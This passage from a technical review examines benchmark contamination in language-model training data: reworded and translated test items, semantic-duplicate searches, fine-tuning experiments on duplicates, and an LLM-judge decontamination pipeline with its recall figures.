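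It is less clear whether the overlap inflated the scores. The CoDIT scores fell by one and a half to three points, but the filtered runs also used less than a third as many examples. The smaller training set probably caused much of the drop, since scores also fell on WildBench, where there were hardly any copies to remove. A run on 80,000 unfiltered examples would separate the two effects.

The type of benchmark probably matters more. AlpacaEval and WildBench use a judge model to rate responses to open-ended requests, so there is no single answer to memorise. A student that reproduces the teacher's response word for word gets whatever score the judge gives that response, whereas one that reproduces a correct solution on a benchmark like GSM8K gets full marks. The small effect on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence about the effect of copied mathematics problems. Ichinose and colleagues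 also did not report new scores for MT-Bench, which had the largest overlap and which they had used to tune one of the method's settings.

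## What gets through when the test question is reworded?

N-gram searches miss reworded questions, which matters if training on a reworded question can raise a model's score on the original. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, were the first to show clearly that it can. They trained small models on reworded versions of whole benchmarks, and the models scored as high as GPT-4 on the originals.

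### Training on a reworded test

Yang and colleagues had a language model such as GPT-4 rewrite each test item, then ran a standard contamination check on the new version. If the check flagged it, the model rewrote the item again. One GSM8K problem is about a woman who sells duck eggs. Its rewrite shares at most four consecutive words with the original, so its coverage under the Tülu 3 rule is zero.

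For HumanEval, they changed the names, style and method of each program but not what it does. They also translated MMLU into Chinese, and HumanEval from Python into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. These are the results for models with 13 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Training data | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Reworded in English | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| MMLU | Translated into Chinese | 54.8 | 80.9 |
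| GSM8K | Reworded in English | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | Reworded in Python | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval | Translated into C | 36.0 | 48.2 |
| HumanEval | Translated into all five languages | 36.0 | 67.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. The Chinese result is the most striking because the model gained 26 points on the English test even though the translation keeps almost none of the English wording.

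These scores are closer to a worst case than to what accidental contamination would produce. The models trained only on a version of the entire test, with 16 passes for MMLU. Yang and colleagues also held out no test items, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of memorising answers from that of practising the type of problem. But practice on some 1,300 problems is unlikely to explain the rise from 29% to 95% on GSM8K.

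*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes a similar experiment with models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of each question, and the researchers trained the models on the one that shared the fewest 5-grams with the original. Scores on the original questions rose here too.

### A detector in two steps

Yang and colleagues combined two methods to find reworded test items. For each item, an embedding search retrieves the *k* most similar training texts. A strong language model, in their case GPT-4, then checks whether each text is the same problem as the test item.

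The judge model is there because similarity alone separates rewordings from related problems poorly. Lambert and colleagues preferred n-grams for the same reason. Yang and colleagues found that the right similarity threshold varied by subject. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 produced many false matches in abstract algebra.

Each test set had 200 pairs of texts, half of them rewordings and half random pairings. The two-step detector had an F1 score of at least 0.94 on every set, including the translations. A score of 1 would mean that it found every rewording and raised no false alarms. A 10-gram search scored zero on all the rewordings, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on accidental rewording, because the procedure was designed to produce text that such a search would miss. The random pairs also made the test easier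 than real use, in which the judge has to reject the closest texts in a large dataset.

They then ran the detector on public training data:

| Training data | Benchmark | Reworded items found | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack, 4 GB sample (public code) | HumanEval | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data, 2.4 GB sample (public code) | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| RedPajama, 16 GB sample (public code) | HumanEval | 14 | 8.5% |
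| CodeAlpaca (synthetic) | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code (synthetic) | HumanEval | 13 | 7.9% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct (synthetic) | MMLU | 75 | 0.5% |
| MATHInstruct | MATH | 769 | 15.4% |
| MATH's own training set | MATH | 79 | 1.6% |

CodeAlpaca is the closest of these to the data that prompt-only checks are meant for. A GPT-3.5 model wrote its 20,000 examples, and developers used them to train several well-known models, including the first Tülu. One of the 21 matches asks for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, which is also a HumanEval problem. The text doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 was repeating HumanEval or producing an exercise that appears in many programming courses.

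### The search of the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They use "soft contamination" to mean training on semantic duplicates, which are texts that match a test item in content but not in wording. They also reviewed what seven leading developers had disclosed about their own checks. Every method the developers named compares wording, mostly through n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check, and it gives no details.

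Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They embedded 1% of its two pretraining collections and all of its instruction data: about 2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They compared these with four benchmarks:

- MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with test cases
- CodeForces, 468 problems from programming contests
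- MuSR, 250 murder mysteries in which the model has to pick the murderer from two suspects
- ZebraLogic, 1,000 logic grid puzzles

The search covered answers as well as prompts. In the instruction data, the researchers embedded each prompt together with its completion, and each MBPP task together with its solution, so a match could come from either part. The pretraining data has no such division, so there they searched for tasks and solutions separately. When judging MBPP matches, however, they told the judge model to consider the task and ignore any code. The resulting figures therefore mostly describe training texts that set the same task, though a search of the prompts alone might have missed some of them.

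For each test item and dataset, the researchers took either the 100 most similar texts or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash classified the pairs, smaller models were trained on its classifications to do the same, and a further pass re-examined the pairs flagged as duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did about 76% of CodeForces problems.

The researchers checked the judge against pairs they had labelled by hand. It missed duplicates more often than it reported false ones. A CodeForces problem that is a special case of a training problem counts as a duplicate, but the judge missed 30% of these. It reported no duplicates among the 46 CodeForces pairs that people had labelled unrelated or merely related. On MBPP, it mistook unrelated pairs for duplicates about 5% of the time.

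If a problem counts as duplicated when any of 100 candidates matches it, even a small error rate produces many false matches. At an error rate of 5%, 99% of problems would get at least one by chance. For MBPP, about 40 of every 100 sampled candidates counted as duplicates, which is better evidence of real duplication because errors of this size would produce far fewer. The CodeForces figure of 76% is less certain. The smaller model trained for that benchmark wrongly flagged 3 of 384 non-duplicates in its validation test. At that rate, more than half of the problems would get a false match, so the 76% depends on how well the further pass removed false matches.

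A search can also miss duplicates by checking too few similar texts. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the most similar text for each. Yang and colleagues also checked only the most similar text in CodeAlpaca, so their figure for that dataset is probably too low.

The problem with ZebraLogic was simpler. The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of its puzzles, and of 70% or more of those with grids of 4×4 or larger, which an n-gram search of the prompts could have found. Spiesberger and colleagues think these copies explain why Olmo 3's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates of either kind, so the later rise of 4.5 points could easily have happened without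 the copies.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues made their own duplicates to measure the effect on scores. Each MuSR mystery is based on a logic tree of facts and inferences, so they generated new stories from the same tree, and in some versions they also changed branches that don't affect who did it. They paraphrased the ZebraLogic puzzles, shuffled the clues, and replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote alternative solutions.

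They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of each benchmark, and tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. The controls were True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent with standard errors:

| Benchmark and training data | Trained half | Other half | Control |
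|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, before fine-tuning | 66.0 ± 3.0 (whole) | – | 28.3 ± 3.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 ± 2.1 | 87.3 ± 2.1 | 27.7 ± 3.2 |
| New story, same tree | 85.8 ± 2.2 | 86.2 ± 2.2 | 29.3 ± 3.3 |
| New story, several branches changed | 87.5 ± 2.1 | 87.9 ± 2.1 | 29.8 ± 3.3 |
| **ZebraLogic**, before fine-tuning | 36.9 ± 1.5 (whole) | – | 50.1 ± 1.5 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 ± 1.6 | 43.4 ± 1.6 | 49.5 ± 1.5 |
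| Paraphrased | 39.2 ± 1.5 | 36.2 ± 1.5 | 49.3 ± 1.5 |
| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 28.4 ± 1.4 | 50.4 ± 1.5 |
| **MBPP**, before fine-tuning | 46.4 ± 3.4 (whole) | – | 55.3 ± 3.9 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 ± 3.3 | 48.8 ± 3.5 | 49.2 ± 3.9 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 ± 3.4 | 53.6 ± 3.4 | 67.0 ± 3.7 |

The errors for the MuSR and ZebraLogic halves correspond to the number of problems in the whole benchmark. With half as many problems, they would be about 1.4 times as large.

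On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points whether the model trained on exact copies or on new stories, and it rose just as much on the half of the mysteries that the model had not trained on. Memorised answers cannot explain the gain on that half, so the model must have learned to solve this kind of mystery, or at least to imitate a teacher that could. Its final score also depended on the teacher. In shorter runs, students of Claude Opus 4.5, which gets 91.6% on MuSR, reached 86–87%, while students of GPT-4.1 mini, which gets 84%, reached 81–83%.

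ZebraLogic gave nearly the opposite result. Only exact copies clearly helped. Paraphrases made little difference, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by almost nine points. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the original test.

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised MBPP scores moderately, by 8.7 points on the trained half and 7.2 on the held-back half. Each gain has a standard error of nearly five points, so neither is firmly established. Before fine-tuning, the model already scored about six points higher on the held-back half. The gains would be roughly 12 points on the trained half and 4 on the held-back half if each were compared with its own starting score.

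### A mixture with 5% duplicates

Developers do not normally fine-tune on test duplicates alone, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary data. They took 10,000 fine-tuning examples with no known contamination and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. Other runs used exact copies instead, or only clean data. These are the accuracies after ten passes through the data, with *p*-values for the difference between semantic duplicates and clean data:

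| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 | 0.001 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 0.009 |

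Compared with training on clean data, training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 13 to 17 points on the half of the mysteries whose duplicates were used, and by 10 to 11 points on the other half. So only three to six points came from training on versions of those particular mysteries. When trained on exact copies, the two Qwen models memorised nearly everything.

The Olmo 3 result depends on how long training lasted. After five passes, semantic duplicates had made no significant difference to Olmo 3's scores on either half. Part of the later gap appeared because the score of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% on the other half between the fifth pass and the tenth.

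The dose is realistic only for some benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues based it on MBPP, where 40% of the candidates in the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts for each problem. A typical CodeForces problem had only a few duplicates in all the data they searched. The experiment models simple, common exercises reasonably well, but it probably exaggerates the effect for harder problems.

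It also lacks a control that trains on new mysteries based on different logic trees, which would show whether duplicates help more than ordinary practice does. The researchers had the software to write such mysteries. They did train on texts from the Olmo 3 data with embeddings similar to MuSR's, which barely changed the score, but the data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. That result shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but it doesn't rule out that practice on new mysteries would.

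### Leaked question or ordinary practice?

Many of the pairs counted as duplicates in the Olmo 3 search were different problems that the same algorithm solves. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted a sample of their matches by type, such pairs were the largest group, at 43% for MBPP and 63% for CodeForces. Only about 30% of the MBPP pairs and 27% of the CodeForces pairs were restatements or translations of the test problem.

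Some CodeForces matches are plainly leaks. In one test problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. A prompt in the fine-tuning data describes the same game, with the same names and the same limits of 500 test cases and 5,000 cakes. These details are too specific to match by coincidence.

An MBPP match is harder to classify. The test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training problem is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the test problem into the training problem, but seeing that is arguably the skill the test should measure. Another match is a one-line function in a C-like language for the volume of a sphere. In C, its `4/3` rounds down to 1, so the function gives the wrong volume.

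MBPP is particularly prone to such matches. *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder coding benchmark, reports that MBPP's descriptions average about 16 words and that 77% of its problems concern mathematics or lists. In a description that short, changing one word near the middle is enough to avoid detection under the Tülu 3 rule. Two people could also write nearly the same short exercise by chance.

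Developers disagree about whether to count these cases. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, describes an embedding search that compared fine-tuning instructions with benchmark questions. Its developers counted a match only if the two had the same meaning and tested the same thing, and excluded "semantically related but independently constructed examples". Palavalli and colleagues also exclude general practice at a task from their definition. Yang and colleagues left open whether to count a GSM8K training problem about the ages of three people that has the same structure as a test problem but different names and numbers. They worry that a model trained on such pairs may memorise the method and fail on anything else.

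Where a duplicate came from may matter less than whether the benchmark has more of them than the tasks it represents. Let $b$ be the share of benchmark items with a duplicate in the training data, $u$ the same share for the problems that users bring, and $g$ the average gain from having a duplicate. If the two sets of problems are otherwise equally hard, then

$$\text{overstatement} = g\,(b - u)$$

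If every MBPP exercise and every short Python task that users ask for has a duplicate in the training data, the MBPP score correctly predicts performance on those tasks. It would still poorly predict performance on unfamiliar problems, where $u$ is lower. A developer could estimate $u$ by running the same search for problems published after the training data was collected, since any duplicates of those must be coincidental.

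Some evidence on $g$ predates the Olmo 3 study. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched public code for the benchmarks' reference solutions rather than their questions. For 20.8% of MBPP problems, The Stack contained a program that matched the solution in wording or structure. StarCoderBase, a series of models trained on The Stack, did better on these problems than on the rest. Two model series trained on a different collection generally did worse on them, so the problems were not simply easier.

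*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1, a small coding model trained partly on synthetic exercises. Its developers removed the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and trained the model again. On the 71 problems that had close matches among the original exercises, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.6%, a loss of five problems. Some of that loss may come from training on fewer exercises, so the gain from the close matches themselves was probably modest.

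Spiesberger and colleagues rely on two control benchmarks, True Detective and ARC-Challenge. They argue that if training on duplicates had improved the model's general ability, its scores on these related tests should have risen too, and they did not. But neither is a sensitive control. True Detective is much harder than MuSR (the model started at 28% on it, against 66% on MuSR), so a moderate improvement in reasoning might not show. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic grids.

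HumanEval is much closer to MBPP, since both ask for short Python functions, and its score did rise after training on semantic duplicates, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The researchers did not expect this, and suggest that their duplicates were varied and good enough to require some generalization. Overlap between the two benchmarks probably doesn't explain the gain, because training on exact copies of the same MBPP tasks lowered the HumanEval score to 49.2%.

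The solutions may explain the gain. Claude Opus 4.5 had to use a different approach each time, pass the benchmark's tests and put a comment above every line, so the model trained on its solutions may simply have learned to write better Python. Training on the same kind of solutions to exercises that match neither benchmark would test this. If the HumanEval score rose by as much, the gain would come from ordinary learning from a strong teacher.

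## How much does a check by meaning recover, if it still reads only prompts?

Yang and colleagues paired an embedding search with a judge model in 2023. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a similar pipeline that NVIDIA ran on its data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. NVIDIA also published the settings, the judge's instructions and the results of an accuracy test, which give a fair idea of how much a search by meaning can recover from prompts alone.

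The pipeline ignores the completions, many of which other models wrote. For mathematics and science, the developers kept an existing set of problems and had Kimi K3 write new solutions. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the mathematical proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote the competition programs. The developers then discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens, so the rest are far longer than most test questions.

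### Choosing pairs for the judge

The developers' figures imply about 23 million training examples and 30,000 test questions from 30 benchmarks. Asking a judge model about every possible pair would take some 700 billion calls. The pipeline therefore uses two cheap measures to pick out the pairs worth judging:

1. It reduces each training example to its problem statement, which is the user turn in fine-tuning data and the prompt in reinforcement-learning data. It also strips any template text that recurs throughout a dataset.
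2. It measures verbatim overlap, the share of the test question's n-grams that also occur in the training prompt, using runs of 8 and 13 words.
3. It measures semantic overlap, the embedding similarity of the closest pair of short windows from the two texts.
4. For each test question, it shortlists the 20 training prompts with the highest combined score and the top two on each measure, which makes at most 24.
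5. It passes a shortlisted pair to the judge only if the verbatim overlap is at least 0.5 or the semantic overlap at least 0.75.
6. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the pair one of six labels and a severity from 0 to 4.
7. The pipeline removes the training example if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or more.

For a test question $q$ and a training prompt $d$, the two measures are

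$$V(q,d) = \frac{|G_n(q) \cap G_n(d)|}{|G_n(q)|} \qquad\qquad S(q,d) = \max_{i,j}\, \cos\big(e(q_i),\, e(d_j)\big)$$

where $G_n$ is the set of n-grams in a text, $q_i$ and $d_j$ are windows of the two texts, and $e$ is the embedding. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction.

Small changes lower the verbatim measure $V$ more than they lower coverage under the Tülu 3 rule, because $V$ counts n-grams instead of tokens. Changing 95 to 85 in the baker problem leaves coverage at 29/30, but it breaks 8 of the problem's 23 8-grams and lowers $V$ to 65%. Replacing "rolls" with "buns" throughout leaves only three 8-grams intact, or 13%, well below the gate. That version has to be found with the embeddings, which is probably possible because its meaning has hardly changed.

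Each window is 512 bytes long, and a new one starts every 256 bytes. The baker problem takes up 144 bytes, so at least one window contains all of it, wherever it sits in a long prompt. Other text fills the rest of that window and may lower the similarity, but much less than if a single embedding represented a whole 500-word prompt.

The similarity threshold can be fairly low because the judge rejects pairs that are merely alike. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier check that used the same lower limit of 0.75, after a search for exact matches and shared 8-grams. Unlike the Nemotron pipeline, that check also had an upper limit. It discarded pairs with a similarity above 0.95, on the grounds that exact matching had already found them. The two steps together could miss a short question with one word changed, because it may score above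 0.95 without being an exact match or sharing an 8-gram.

### The six labels

The judge receives the training prompt and the test question, and has to decide whether training on the prompt would give an unfair advantage on the question. It writes a one-sentence reason before its verdict. The baker problem can illustrate each label:

| Label | A training prompt that fits it | Contaminating? |
|---|---|---|
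| direct_copy | The baker problem with "buns" instead of "rolls" | Yes |
| paraphrase | "From 14 trays holding a dozen rolls apiece, a bakery sold 95 by midday..." | Yes |
| answer_leakage | The baker problem with a different ending: "She sells the remaining rolls for 50 cents each. How much does she earn from them?" | Yes |
| method_leakage | "A farmer packs 11 crates with 15 apples each. He sells 80 and gives 6 to his sister. How many are left?" | Yes |
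| style_overlap | A baker fills 9 trays with 20 rolls each and drops one tray | No |
| no_contamination | A question about the capital of Peru | No |

In the answer_leakage example, the test answer, 64, does not appear in the prompt, and the prompt's own final answer is 32 dollars. But a worked solution has to calculate that 64 rolls remain before it can price them, so a student model that trains on the solution also trains on the test answer. The judge reads only the prompt, so it has to infer what the solution would contain.

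The pipeline can therefore detect some contamination in completions without searching them. This works only when the prompt largely determines the completion's content, as a mathematics problem does. A prompt that asks for three word problems with solutions gives almost no indication of which problems the teacher will write.

The method_leakage label is harder to apply because it covers any problem that uses the same method with different details or numbers. The farmer problem fits, but so do thousands of other school exercises, most of which are ordinary practice under Palavalli and colleagues' definition.

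In the Nemotron pipeline, the severity rating decides these cases. The judge's instructions describe only the ends of the scale, where 0 means the example is harmless to keep and 4 means it must be removed. They don't describe a 3, the lowest rating that leads to removal, so how much ordinary practice the pipeline removes depends on the judge model's own standard. Another model might apply a different one. The judge also rates its confidence in the severity, but the removal rule doesn't use that rating. A count of removals by label would show how much the method_leakage category matters.

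### Recall on artificial contamination

No one knows which examples in a real training set are contaminated, so the developers made contaminated examples by altering the questions in two benchmarks in 13 ways. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks that a model carries out on the command line) and GPQA Diamond. Some changes, such as random character errors, affected only the surface of the text. Others cropped the question, dropped words or hid it among other questions. A language model other than the judge wrote paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions.

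The developers applied the changes at four strengths. The totals of 4,361 and 9,702 altered texts come to 49 versions of each question, which is consistent with one exact copy plus four strengths of each of the other twelve changes. As negatives, they used 731 unaltered questions from SWE-bench Pro and 12,032 from MMLU-Pro, which are other benchmarks in the same fields.

This table gives the share of altered texts that each method found by itself:

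| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim overlap of at least 0.5 | 26.3% | about a quarter |
| Semantic overlap of at least 0.85 | 61.2% | 47.4% |
| Judge, severity of at least 3 | 87.5% | 79.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, the judge must have found at least 83% of the texts that verbatim overlap missed. This minimum assumes that the judge also found everything verbatim overlap caught. Embeddings alone did much worse than the judge, partly because they needed a threshold of 0.85 to avoid flagging any negatives.

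The judge flagged only one of the 12,763 negatives, but real data is harder because the judge has to assess the closest matches to each question among millions of prompts. It rated about 3% of the real pairs it examined as severe contamination. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of clean pairs, about a third of those ratings would be mistakes. Such mistakes would remove little training data, but they would exaggerate how much of each benchmark had leaked.

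The developers also report recall for each kind of change:

| Change | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Upper and lower case swapped | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Hidden among other questions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nearby words reordered | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra spaces | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
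| Character errors | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Only the middle kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Only the end kept | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Abstraction | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words dropped | 67.1% | 55.3% |

These figures count a text as found if any of the three methods matched it to the right question, but the pipeline removes an example only if the judge calls it a match. Weighted by the number of texts, the figures average about 89% and 82%, slightly higher than the 87.5% and 79.1% for the judge alone.

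The results for paraphrases, which are the most relevant to reworded questions, are very good. The pipeline did worse on translations of GPQA questions, missing about one in five. The developers attribute the lower recall on GPQA to its short multiple-choice questions, which contain less distinctive text than Terminal-Bench's long task descriptions.

Many of the other misses matter less. Training on a fragment that leaves out the part asking the question would probably not raise a model's score much. The developers counted every altered text as contaminated, however much it differed from the original, so in this respect the recall figures are too low.

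But the test includes no cases made to fit answer_leakage or method_leakage, such as the baker problem with a question about earnings or the farmer with his apples. The closest change is abstraction, which turns the test question into a more general problem, and its recall was only 74% and 65%. The judge in the Olmo 3 search had a similar weakness with special cases of training problems. Nemotron 3.5's developers describe their alterations as an approximation of how contamination arises in practice.

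### What the pipeline removed

The pipeline removed 14,793 fine-tuning examples and 5,878 reinforcement-learning examples. Together these made up about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of all the questions checked.

The matches were concentrated in a few benchmarks. MMLU-Pro had 1,254 matched questions, about a tenth of its questions. A quarter of MATH-500, a selection from MATH, had a match. So did about 15% of IFBench, which tests whether models follow unusual formatting instructions, and about 15% of KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors. Eight of the 30 benchmarks, mostly recent ones that test agents or expert knowledge, had no matches.

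The examples show why a search by wording would not have been enough:

- **Mathematics.** Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese. Some also asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. If the test answer were 3/8, the training answer would be 11, and the solution would normally reach 3/8 first.
- **Chat.** Prompts from a chat benchmark turned up in seven other languages, sometimes with new numbers. One was a popular puzzle about travelling a short distance, with 50 metres in place of 500.
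- **Command-line tasks.** Terminal-Bench descriptions appeared almost word for word inside longer prompts, after instructions for setting up the environment and with different file paths.
- **Expert questions.** Questions from Humanity's Last Exam appeared as copies, as paraphrases, and as problems whose solution contains the test answer as an intermediate step.

The Chinese problems share almost no n-grams with the English test. The wording comparison that Zhu and colleagues ran on CHIMERA could have found the copies of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but not most of the paraphrases or the problems with a test answer in the middle of their solutions.

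If the pipeline had the same recall on real data as the judge had in the synthetic test, it missed about 3,000 to 5,500 contaminated prompts. This estimate is uncertain because the developers chose the mix of alterations in that test, and real data might contain many more translations or plain copies. The counts also do not show how much the removed examples would have raised scores. Measuring that would require training a second model with those examples left in.

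The check also doesn't cover every benchmark on which the developers report results. They chose the 30 partly by using CoDeC, a method that probes a trained model for traces of a benchmark. The list omits LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and Apex-Shortlist, a mathematics benchmark. The larger Nemotron model scored 88% on both, so the search provides no direct evidence about those two scores.

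The developers plan to release the pipeline as part of NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's open toolkit for preparing training data. Others could then run the same check with the benchmarks they use.

### Which routes stay open

For copied questions, the remaining gaps are mostly practical. As the developers point out, the judge can assess only the pairs that the low-compute measures select. A contaminated example stays in the data if it scores below the threshold or falls outside the question's shortlist.

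The shortlist holds only 24 prompts, which may be too few when a dataset contains many versions of the same question. Evol CodeAlpaca has 30 or more matches for each affected HumanEval problem, so a limit of 24 would leave some in the data, although a second run on the cleaned data could find more. Nemotron 3.5's developers processed their data in several runs, so the limit probably applied to each run separately.

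The synthetic test cannot have measured this loss. With a limit of 24 candidates for each of the 89 Terminal-Bench questions, the judge would have received at most 2,136 pairs, but it identified about 3,800 altered texts. The developers must have raised the limit or tested the texts in batches.

The check can also miss overlap in very long prompts, because the judge receives at most 8,000 characters of each text, taken from the beginning and the end. If the baker problem sat in the middle of a 50,000-character prompt, the n-gram search would find it, but the judge would not receive that part and would probably clear the example.

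Reworded questions are much less likely to get past a check by meaning than an n-gram search. The paraphrase results suggest that the judge identifies most of the reworded questions that reach it. The least certain cases are problems that share only a method with a test problem, or that contain one as a step.

Test material in the answer can still get through. The developers acknowledge that the pipeline scores only the problem statement and misses contamination from shared answers or other material. The request for three word problems would probably not pass the gate to reach the judge, and if it did, the judge would not flag it. A stronger embedding model or a better judge would not fix this.

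Any of the three teacher models that wrote the reasoning data may also have trained on test questions, and the Nemotron pipeline would remove the same 20,671 examples whether or not they had. This risk may be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts the test items that models can reproduce together with their answers, and reports a sharp increase within a month.

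## Can test content sit in the answer when the prompt is clean?

A completion can contain test material even if its prompt has nothing in common with the test. The teacher model may write a test question when someone asks for practice problems, reproduce a benchmark it has memorised, or solve a test problem while working on another task. If it can search the web, it may include test items from the pages it opens. Even the Nemotron pipeline would miss test material from all four routes unless the prompt contained signs of it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

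### Practice problems on request

In the simplest case, a prompt asks for three word problems and the teacher's answer includes the baker problem. Whether a prompt-only check finds it depends on how the developer stores the teacher's output. In CodeAlpaca, GPT-3.5 wrote both the tasks and the answers, and each task became a separate prompt, so a search of the prompts could find the test-like tasks. If the developers had stored a whole worksheet of tasks as one completion, the search would have missed them. Yang and colleagues cite CodeAlpaca and the phi-1 exercises as examples of subtle contamination in model-written data.

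The largest check of long model-written texts is in *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026). Tao, Peng and colleagues had a Qwen3.5 model write 686,000 textbooks, then removed every book that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark's test items. The removed books made up about 0.07% of the 32 billion tokens, or roughly 500 books of typical length.

These matches are weak evidence that teacher models write test questions from memory. The model wrote each section of the books from ten existing passages, and about the same share of those passages matched the benchmarks, so it may have copied the wording from them. A shared run of 13 words could also be a definition or quotation that the benchmark took from elsewhere. The books were for mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, and had no prompts to check.

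*From Amateur to Master* (2025) compares training samples with benchmark questions by meaning. The researchers generated course material in subjects such as psychology and statistics, then used embeddings to find the closest benchmark question to each sample. The percentages they report for five subjects work out to 25 of 20,685 samples with a similarity of at least 0.8. They looked at the samples above 0.9 and found topics that anyone studying the subject would cover. But a single embedding of a long passage could miss a short test question inside it.

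This route is plausible but probably rare, at least for word-for-word copies. For example, the problems GPT-5 wrote for CHIMERA shared no 13-gram with the two benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues checked. There seems to be no documented case of a released fine-tuning dataset in which a model asked for practice problems wrote a test question in its completion.

### Recitation from memory

A teacher that has memorised a benchmark is more likely to write the baker problem than one that has to invent it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested several models for this kind of memory. They cut off each benchmark question after 80%, 60% or 40% of its length and had the model continue the text, always choosing the most probable next token. They then counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the question exactly:

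| Model | Benchmark | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

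The first column overstates memorisation, because the last few words of a question are sometimes easy to guess. Guessing rarely works when a model sees only 60% or 40% of the text. The LiveMathBench problems come from a version dated May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5, and neither model could complete any of them from 60% of the text. So a better sense of how mathematics problems tend to end does not fully explain Qwen's results on MATH-500.

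Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect *n*th power, and solved it correctly, while Llama continued with a different question.

The Tülu 3 rule can miss a memorised question when the prompt contains only part of it. A prompt might contain just the first 12 of the baker problem's 30 words, "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 95", perhaps because a user pasted only part of the text. That is 40% of the problem, which is below the 50% threshold. If the teacher has memorised the problem, the completion could supply the other 18 words and the solution.

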